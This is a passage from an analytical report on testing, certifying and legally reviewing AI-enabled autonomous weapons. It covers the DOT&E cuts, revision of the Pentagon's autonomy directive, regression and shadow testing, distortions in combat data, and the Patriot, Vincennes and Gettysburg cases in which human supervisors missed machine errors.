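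Before forces use a weapon, a safety board of specialists, such as the US Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, examines whether it could harm the people who store, carry or launch it. The board might ask whether a dropped munition could detonate, or whether a software fault could arm a warhead on the launcher. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires the most thorough analysis and testing where software controls a potentially deadly hazard and nobody can intervene. A board's approval is good evidence that the weapon is unlikely to cause accidents in the depot or on deck, but much weaker evidence that its software can tell a tank from a lorry, because target recognition isn't the board's main subject.

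### What a lawyer needs to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it, but the United States has reviewed its weapons under national policy since the 1970s. Article 36 doesn't specify who conducts the review or how, and states need not publish the result.

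A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. For a rifle, the reviewer can judge most of this from the design and a few firing trials. For a weapon that hunts radars, a lawyer can at least check the signal library with an engineer's help.

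Reading the code or the specification isn't enough to establish what a learned recogniser will do. Two networks can run identical code but have different weights, so that one distinguishes ambulances from armoured vehicles and the other doesn't. Only tests can show which one does. The specification describes what the manufacturer wanted the weapon to do, so a lawyer who has read it still has poor evidence of how the weapon behaves.

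The reviewer therefore needs error rates for each type of object, because an average could hide repeated attacks on fire engines. The reviewer also needs to know the conditions in which testers measured those rates, which software version the tests covered, how the weapon behaves outside its operating envelope, and how many civilian objects it will encounter per search. If the legal argument relies on an operator to stop wrong attacks, the reviewer needs evidence that operators do stop them.

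No treaty sets how many wrong attacks in 100 make a weapon indiscriminate, so even complete test data can't by themselves show whether a weapon is lawful. A reviewer can compare the weapon with existing ones, or with what a trained crew would hit in the same place. The likely result is a conditional approval, similar to a task-based licence, that might allow use in deserts but not in towns. Because a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully, the commander still has to judge each attack.

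Lawyers get better data if they say what they need before testers settle the test plan, and the preliminary review under Directive 3000.09 lets them do this. They may have little time later. In a September 2026 memo on weapons against drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected version in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Ten days may well be enough to read good test data on a gun that shoots at drones, but the limit does more harm if lawyers respond to it by asking for less data.

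### Britain and India

Britain relies more on general rules for AI, safety and weapons than on a special review. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns ethical principles such as reliability and human responsibility into duties for projects, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A defence standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to supply a safety case. Military lawyers review new weapons under Article 36.

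India's armed forces presented the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework in October 2024. It covers reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy, and sets the depth of assessment according to risk. It applies to military AI in general, so a system for sorting maintenance records falls under the same principles as a target recogniser.

The British system requires a safety argument from the manufacturer, while the American one relies mainly on independent tests and named approval points. In principle, the two approaches complement each other. Reviewers of the argument can notice that nobody tested the munition near an airport, and independent testers can then find that it attacks the airport. The Nimrod shows the risk of relying on the argument alone, particularly when the company selling the system wrote it.

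### Who is independent of whom

Several groups check an American weapon, and each is independent of some interested parties but not of others:

| Check | Who does it | Separate from | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental tests | Manufacturer and government testers | Only partly from the manufacturer | Largely the programme office |
| Operational tests | The service's test agency | Manufacturer, programme office | The service that wants the weapon |
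| Oversight of tests | DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office | Manufacturer, services | Secretary of defense, with reports to Congress |
| Safety review | Service safety board | Manufacturer, programme office | The service |
| Legal review | Defense Department lawyers | Manufacturer | The service or the department |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Programme office | Secretary of defense |

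Everyone in the table except the manufacturer works within the Defense Department. DOT&E comes closest to an outside check, because its director answers directly to the secretary and sends Congress an annual report. American law also largely keeps manufacturers out of the operational tests of their own weapons, except for work they would also do in combat.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The fiscal year 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

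The services' own agencies still conduct the operational tests, but the cut left fewer people to notice that a test plan has no decoys or that every trial took place on a dry afternoon. Hegseth may be right that some of the work was duplicated, but an independent check also looks like duplication when it confirms the first result.

Other changes would bring testers closer to the people who field the weapons. Hegseth's Project Agincourt is meant to create a single command for autonomous warfare, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would also give a similar command authority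 over operational tests. Testers in such a command would know a great deal about how troops fight, but they would be judging weapons that their own commander is under pressure to field.

The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is independent of the Pentagon. In October 2026 it reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, as described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage, but officials usually have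 little reason to exaggerate their own project's shortcomings.

### Rewriting the directive

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the department's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He cited better technology, the enemy's capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran, Military Times reported. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, had raised the issue because the administration wanted $55 billion for the group that develops such weapons, up from $225 million. She argued that forces were combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace not foreseen when the policy was written.

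On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline for the update. Vincent's 2 December account of the new command's timetable mentions no revised directive.

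One dispute is over what counts as a weapon. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves each in a few seconds. Because a person has selected the targets, the missiles that strike them are semi-autonomous, and the senior review doesn't apply. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) appears from its title to favor a more modest update to the existing definitions. CSIS's wider definition would subject much more software to review, including the software that probably influences the most strikes, but it would give the shrunken test office far more to oversee.

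Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability, though he wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human judgement over the use of force.

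A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further, stating that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

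A secretary of defense can change a directive with a signature, and several bills would write parts of this directive into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would codify the existing review and set criteria for testing. It would also require ways for people to intervene, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies, a substantial new task for an office facing a two-thirds budget cut. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

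Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require approval before development and before fielding, with some exceptions. Its design rules would also cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets. An uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link could engage only targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator had selected beforehand. A weapon that hunts radars could arguably still comply, since an operator can select a type of radar before launch.

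None of these proposals had become law by the autumn. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

### Speed and independent testing

One argument for approving weapons quickly is that soldiers die while they wait for them. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and permits interim approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, ExecutiveGov reports. Delay can also make test results obsolete, since an enemy may change its decoys or jamming within months. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, promise that new systems "will not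 be declared ready on paper". They want to choose which systems to buy in quantity by how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat.

A made-up example shows when haste is justified. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would halve that number. Six months of testing would then mean six more deaths than using the gun immediately. If there is a 20% chance that the gun has a fault that will kill ten people before anyone finds it, skipping the tests would cause two deaths on average, so the base should have the gun at once. Now suppose that a munition for hunting vehicles near a town would save the same number of soldiers, but that the equivalent fault would kill 100 people. Skipping the tests would cause 20 deaths on average, so the army should wait.

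Both answers depend on the 20% figure, which an army can't know without evidence. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to put it at 2%, and so does a command with a deadline. The HX-2 reportedly failed in Ukraine after near-perfect test results, which shows how wrong an optimistic figure can be.

Competitions are useful for ranking weapons, but they exaggerate the winner's reliability. Suppose ten drones, each 90% reliable, fly 20 independent trials each. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 73%, even though all ten are equally reliable. The buyer should test the winner again, on new cases that its manufacturer hasn't seen, before believing the score. Manual 5000.101 already provides for such cases, but somebody has to prepare them and keep them secret.

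Independent testing takes time, and the advocates of speed are right that an unnecessary month of delay can lead to deaths. Its expense is a weaker objection, because the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save by shrinking DOT&E is about half of one per cent of the $55 billion the administration requested for autonomous weapons.

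## Updates, combat data and renewed certification

A certificate covers one configuration of a weapon under stated conditions, and both can change within months. Engineers retrain the target recogniser or fit a new camera, the enemy builds new decoys, or an army that tested its munition in a desert has to fight in a wet forest. No army can repeat a whole test programme after every change, so it has to decide which old results are still valid.

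### How an approval ages

An approval can go out of date even if the weapon stays the same, because it may be used for a new task. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit buildings and other fixed targets. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. When an autonomous weapon is given a new task, testers have to show that its software can perform it.

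Different changes make different results obsolete:

| Change | Results that still count | Results to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Motor, fuze and warhead tests, the proof about the search boundary | Recognition scores, simulated missions, crews' prediction scores |
| New camera | Motor, fuze and warhead tests | Recognition scores, the simulated camera, the boundary proof if the camera alters the munition's flight |
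| New enemy decoy | Results for scenes without the decoy | Recognition with the decoy present |
| New theatre | Software proofs, mechanical tests from a similar climate | Recognition scores, the expected mix of targets and civilian objects, the legal review's conditions |

### When retraining makes one condition worse

Suppose a recogniser does badly in snow, so engineers retrain it with several thousand extra snow scenes. They then run both versions on the same 1,000 test images (the numbers are invented):

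| Condition | Images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground, daylight | 700 | 665 (95%) | 679 (97%) |
| Snow | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| Dusk | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 875 (87.5%) | 929 (92.9%) |

The error rate at dusk has tripled with the update, perhaps because the network now treats dim, bluish light as a sign of snow. A manager who looks only at the average would miss this and release the update. If the army had approved the old version for use at dusk, it would have to withdraw that approval or have the engineers fix the fault.

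The old version's scores are no longer evidence about the weapon, even for dry ground in daylight, where the new version does better. Testers can run the new version on the same labelled images at little cost, because the images were the expensive part. Engineers can also replay recordings of live flights through the new software. But if the new software would have steered the weapon towards a different vehicle, the recording can't show what the camera would have seen next. Testers therefore need a few new live trials, and they learn most from trials in the conditions where the two versions differ.

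### Regression tests and the changes that trigger a review

In a regression test, engineers rerun a fixed set of cases after every change and compare the results case by case. The 20 additional errors at dusk might be the net result of 24 new errors and four corrected ones. Engineers would study the 24 newly misjudged images to find the cause.

A regression test can miss small faults. If an update breaks recognition in 1% of dusk scenes, a test set with 100 independent dusk images will contain none of the affected scenes about 37% of the time. A fixed set also becomes outdated, and the Department of Defense advises updating test data regularly as conditions and threats change. Testers who replace the old images lose the comparison with earlier versions, so it makes sense to keep the old set and add a new one.

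Frequent updates also make it more likely that at least one inadequate version will pass an acceptance test by chance. If the test passes an inadequate version 5% of the time, a manufacturer that submits 20 such versions, each with a fresh test, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests after software changes to check that safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures make it substantially different from the version that was approved. Someone has to judge whether the difference is substantial, usually when a unit is already waiting for the update.

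The FDA, the American medical regulator, lets manufacturers submit a plan in advance that lists the changes they intend to make to a device's AI and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. A similar plan for a munition might allow retraining on new images of listed vehicles, provided that the detection rate falls by no more than two percentage points in any condition and false alarms on ambulances don't rise. A new class of target would still need a full review. The tests would need many images per condition, because with only 100, a two-point fall is a difference of just two images.

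Any trigger for renewed certification depends on knowing what has changed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, for teams that use AI to write software. They must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test the software, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Weapon testers need similar records for learned recognisers, or they can't tell which results belong to which version.

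### Trial running without authority to fire

A new version can run beside the old one during real missions. Both receive the same images, but only the old version controls the weapon, while a recorder logs what the new one would have done. If the two versions label 10,000 objects and disagree about 200, analysts can tell which is more accurate by checking only those 200. Analysts can't learn either version's error rate this way, because the versions don't disagree when they make the same error. To estimate that rate, they also have to check a random sample of the other 9,800.

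This method, often called shadow testing, suits a ship's gun well because the gun's radar scans the sky for months and its computer returns with the recordings. A loitering munition doesn't return, so the army needs a good radio link or a reconnaissance drone that carries the same camera and software. Shadow testing also has the same weakness as replaying recorded flights, because the new version doesn't steer.

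### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a weapon is in service, the Department of Defense recommends collecting telemetry and user feedback, staging realistic scenarios, and having red teams try to make the weapon fail. The department warns that this takes staff and money, may disrupt operations, and creates sensitive data that needs protection.

Monitoring helps only if somebody has the authority to act on the results. For example, if images from a new area are very different from the training images, a commander might suspend use of the weapon there until analysts have labelled a sample of the new images and measured the weapon's accuracy on it.

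Waiting for wrong strikes is a slow way to discover a problem. Suppose the approved error rate is 1%, and the army suspends the weapon if at least three of 50 checked strikes hit the wrong object. If the error rate is still 1%, the army has only about a 1.4% chance of suspending the weapon needlessly. But if the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of a suspension is still only 46%.

Near misses are more common than wrong strikes and can give an earlier warning, but only if crews report them. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, separately from the regulator that could penalise them. A soldier who reports that a munition nearly hit an ambulance may fear an investigation. To be of much use, the central register in the Senate's defence bill would therefore need to protect those who report in a similar way. It would also need to record the number of launches,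 because four incidents in 40 launches are far more serious than four in 4,000.

### Why learning during a mission defeats certification

Some software can go on learning after launch. The Department of Defense sees a possible advantage in this, because a system that has stopped learning behaves predictably, which a fast-moving enemy can exploit. It also notes that test results for software that keeps learning provide "only a snapshot" of performance. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, and nobody may notice until it fails to cross a ploughed field.

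A weapon that learns during use no longer has the configuration that officials approved, and nobody can run a regression test in the minutes before its next decision. If 100 munitions learn separately, there may be 100 different versions by the end of the day. New learning can also erase earlier training on rare but important situations, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. An enemy could use decoys to train the weapon incorrectly.

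A boundary monitor would still keep such a munition inside its area, but would not stop it from learning to attack the wrong vehicles there. It is safer to collect data during missions, retrain the recogniser at base, test it, and send the same version to every unit. This delays updates by hours or days, which may matter a great deal when the enemy changes its jamming every week. Engineers can shorten the delay by automating the regression tests. They can also let the weapon adjust a few settings in flight, such as brightness correction, within a range testers have already covered.

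### What combat records can show

Combat provides data from real streets, in real weather, against an enemy who is trying to win, conditions that test ranges lack. Ukraine's OCHI system, which collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored about two million hours of footage by late 2024, its founder told Reuters.

Little of this material is evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning to strike by itself. It says Russia's V2U has come closest. In a typical Ukrainian system, a pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link during the final approach.

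Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A gain that large is unlikely to be entirely reporting error, and it is plausible because jamming defeats many piloted drones in the last few hundred metres. But a person had already selected the target, so a buyer can't use the figure to judge whether the software would have selected the right one.

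A published hit rate also depends on what the publisher counts. Suppose a unit receives 100 munitions:

| Stage | Munitions |
|---|---|
| Received | 100 |
| Took off | 80 |
| Reached the target area | 50 |
| Hit something | 35 |
| Hit the intended type of target | 28 |
| Destroyed it | 14 |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 70% hit rate (35 of 50), although only 14% of the munitions the unit received destroyed an intended target.

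Selective reporting distorts the figures further. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, and exchange the points for equipment. This is a sensible way to reward success, but it gives crews little reason to upload misses. If half of 100 attacks hit, and crews upload 90% of the hits and 20% of the misses, the archive contains 45 hits and 10 misses, an apparent hit rate of 82%. An analyst can calculate that the true rate lies between 45% and 90%, but only if the total number of attacks is known.

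Analysts often can't establish what a weapon hit. The drone's video stops at impact, and footage from a second drone may show a burning lorry but not who was inside or whether it was already a wreck. Mistaken attacks are especially easy to miss if nobody on the attacker's side can reach the site. Combat records also don't list every tank that a munition flew past, so analysts can't use them to calculate a reliable detection rate.

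Older combat results become less useful for predicting a weapon's performance as the enemy adapts. If a munition hits its target in 160 of 200 attacks, but in only 35 of the next 100 after the enemy introduces a new jammer, its overall hit rate is 65%, almost twice its current rate. Excluding the earlier attacks corrects this but leaves only 100 from which to estimate the hit rate.

Combat records, such as those of the HX-2, are much better at revealing faults than at proving reliability. Armies can also turn combat footage into new test scenes once people have labelled it. None of this helps with a weapon's first missions, for which armies have to rely on evidence from before the war.

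### The counter-drone memo

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026, the Pentagon will reuse old evidence more freely for weapons and other equipment used against drones. Much of this equipment isn't autonomous, but it includes guns that can select and shoot at drones by themselves.

*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's release as reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, says the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review if its configuration and use case stay the same, unless a material change has introduced a new risk. If another service or agency has cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use its documents to speed up their own approval, according to ExecutiveGov. The memo's interim approvals let troops use the equipment before the remaining paperwork is finished.

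Hegseth's main reason, Kommersant reported, is that slow, sequential approvals by separate offices put troops in danger. He added that the department would not disregard the law or safety. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a recent surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. It quotes a spokesman for the counter-drone task force JIATF-401, who said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat. The task force will also store technical data and hazard assessments for all the services.

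Much of this is reasonable. If the Army has shown that a gun's ammunition survives a fall, the Navy learns little by repeating the test. In March the task force adopted standard testing guidelines, which should make it easier for one service to use another's results.

The rule becomes risky if officials define "material change" or "use case" too loosely. A gun with a retrained recogniser is a new configuration, even though it looks the same. A gun at a remote desert base and one beside a civilian airport could both count as "base defence", but their stray rounds and falling debris endanger very different numbers of people. The enemy can also create a new risk without any change to the gun, for example by flying drones that the recogniser mistakes for birds.

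The incentives also favour approval. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and if officials don't answer within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. This should discourage lazy refusals, but it may also deter officials from refusing when they suspect a fault but can't yet prove it. Interim approvals carry less risk if they expire on a fixed date and list the missing tests.

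Hegseth's corrected copy of 5 November mainly changed which lawyers handle completed reviews. None of the changes Vincent lists affects the ban on repeat safety reviews. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate agreement between government agencies.

### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt gives combat data a larger role. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in the October letter quoted by MeriTalk that results in combat, competitions and exercises will determine which systems the military expands and which it drops. Hegseth wants realistic exercises and, where possible, use in combat, according to Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony*.

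West and Strasiser argue that America can gain an advantage by adapting faster than its adversaries. They also promise in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". CSIS likewise warns that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, but recommends starting with exercises that American forces control and analysing each mission systematically.

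A better weapon can have worse combat results, because commanders don't assign missions at random. Suppose drone A hits 80% of easy targets and 40% of hard ones, while drone B hits 70% and 30%. Commanders trust A more, so they send it on 80 hard missions and 20 easy ones, and give B the reverse. A then hits 48 targets out of 100 and B hits 62. A buyer who compared only the totals would drop the better drone. Recording the difficulty of each mission before launch largely prevents this mistake.

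Competitions avoid the problem by giving every drone the same targets, but exercises and demonstrations are usually small. In an Army Research Laboratory study, 13 soldiers operated a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles in a two-week simulation. They coordinated well without feeling more strain as the missions became harder. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) notes that the study didn't show what a real brigade could do.

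Scout AI offers even less evidence. In a demonstration in California, its AI agents found an empty truck and destroyed it with an explosive drone. One success in one attempt shows only that the system is at least 5% reliable, at 95% confidence. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs reports that former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz considers such experiments necessary but stresses how hard it is to verify that these models behave reliably.

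Other critics worry about who sets the limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in April, before either initiative, that the Pentagon was fielding autonomous weapons faster than Congress was acting. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Such a law would limit the harm from a bad update only if the person involved had the time and information to notice the problem.

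West and Strasiser also want each regional command to choose its own mix of systems. This allows for the differences between Europe and the Pacific, but every new combination of weapon, software and theatre needs its own evidence. Their October letter gives no date for starting operational testing. Their 30 November memo set deadlines for consulting Congress and nominating a commander, but Vincent's account of it mentions no deadline for testing.

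## How human supervisors miss machine errors

Armed forces that can't fully trust a weapon's software often add a supervising operator to stop its mistakes. This works only if the operator notices them in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people, although trained soldiers were at the controls both times.

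### The Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed it as a missile flying straight at them. They sent a coded query that a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should answer, and got no reply. They launched an interceptor in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

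The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit didn't display. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from America, so its crew saw little of the surrounding air traffic. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them.

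Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The inquiry's estimate is about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this includes the interceptor's flight because it runs from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. The inquiry's figure is probably the best, since it had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

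One broken IFF device caused all three checks to fail. The classification software counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, and the operators relied on both the software and the missing reply. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the software, the IFF and the operator as three independent systems that all failed, which overstates their independence.

US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not how to spot a false alarm.

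### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they had batteries switch their launchers to standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare for a shot, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

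The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

Central Command's account differs from Hawley's on what was on the screens, though both may refer to the same launch order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and the headquarters had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the headquarters then ordered the launch. Central Command's summary doesn't explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

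According to the summary, the second battery's report made everyone more confident. But that report added almost no evidence if the same interference or software flaw misled both batteries.

### Faults that tests had already shown

Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot's software misclassifying objects. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operators didn't learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but never tested whether they could.

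The IFF's weakness was also known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently.

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the task its automation was designed for. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If identification friend or foe (IFF) had failed on only one flight in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine missiles, so a missing reply was poor evidence that a track was hostile.

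Because of the same ratio, the error rate can look either tiny or alarming. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000, but these shootdowns were two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, can also fire by itself, but its crews have more ways to limit it than Patriot crews had. They write rules about which tracks it may engage, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction, and the captain decides which engagements need a person's approval. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

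The Navy's approach makes a crew think about the automation before an attack, which probably helps them foresee its errors but doesn't protect them against their own. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had measured the airliner correctly. The ship's recordings show the plane climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter.

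The crew of the USS Vincennes had about seven minutes between Iran Air Flight 655's take-off and the missile launch, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so the captain had reason to fear waiting too long. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data. According to a later explanation, the design of the ship's Aegis combat system was partly to blame. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant Navy aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong altitude.

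A more recent case shows that long experience with Aegis hasn't solved the problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and had labelled the two jets "unknown". They also wrongly believed that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, although both had been failing for weeks. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

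These findings mostly concern people, planning and broken equipment, so they are weak evidence about errors in Aegis's own software. But as with the Tornado, people treated a missing friendly signal as meaningful even though the equipment that should have sent it was unreliable. The Navy also found a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Having several people in a control room provides little safeguard if none of them challenges the captain.

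### What a supervisor adds

A simple model shows what a supervisor can achieve. Suppose the machine proposes a wrong engagement in a share *p* of cases, and the supervisor catches a share *c* of those. The remaining error rate is

*p*(1 − *c*).

If a weapon would attack wrongly in 2% of cases (*p*) and its supervisor stops 30% of those attacks (*c*), the rate of wrong attacks falls only to 1.4%.

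Supervisors also stop some correct engagements. If they stop a share *w* of these, the force loses (1 − *p*)*w* of all proposed engagements. With *w* = 5%, the supervisor stops 60 wrong engagements and 490 correct ones out of 10,000 proposals. That may be worthwhile for a munition that hunts vehicles near a town, where missing a lorry matters much less than destroying an ambulance. It would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, because stopping any of the 490 correct engagements could let a missile through.

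The accident record isn't enough to calculate *c*. Investigators know that Patriot units hit two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, but a crew that correctly rejects a false target may leave no public record. Testers have to measure *c* and *w* by giving operators a mix of correct and wrong proposals.

### Time pressure and workload

Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, as Missy Cummings notes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 500 metres in that time. Checking whether the machine is right takes much longer. Cummings adds that people under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information.

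Supervising more weapons leaves less time for each check. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a proposed attack and catches half of the errors among the attacks checked. Each munition proposes one attack every two minutes, and attacks that nobody checks go ahead. If the proposals arrive at regular intervals, the model with *p* = 2% gives these results:

| Munitions | Proposals per minute | Share checked | Errors caught (*c*) | Remaining error rate |
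|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |
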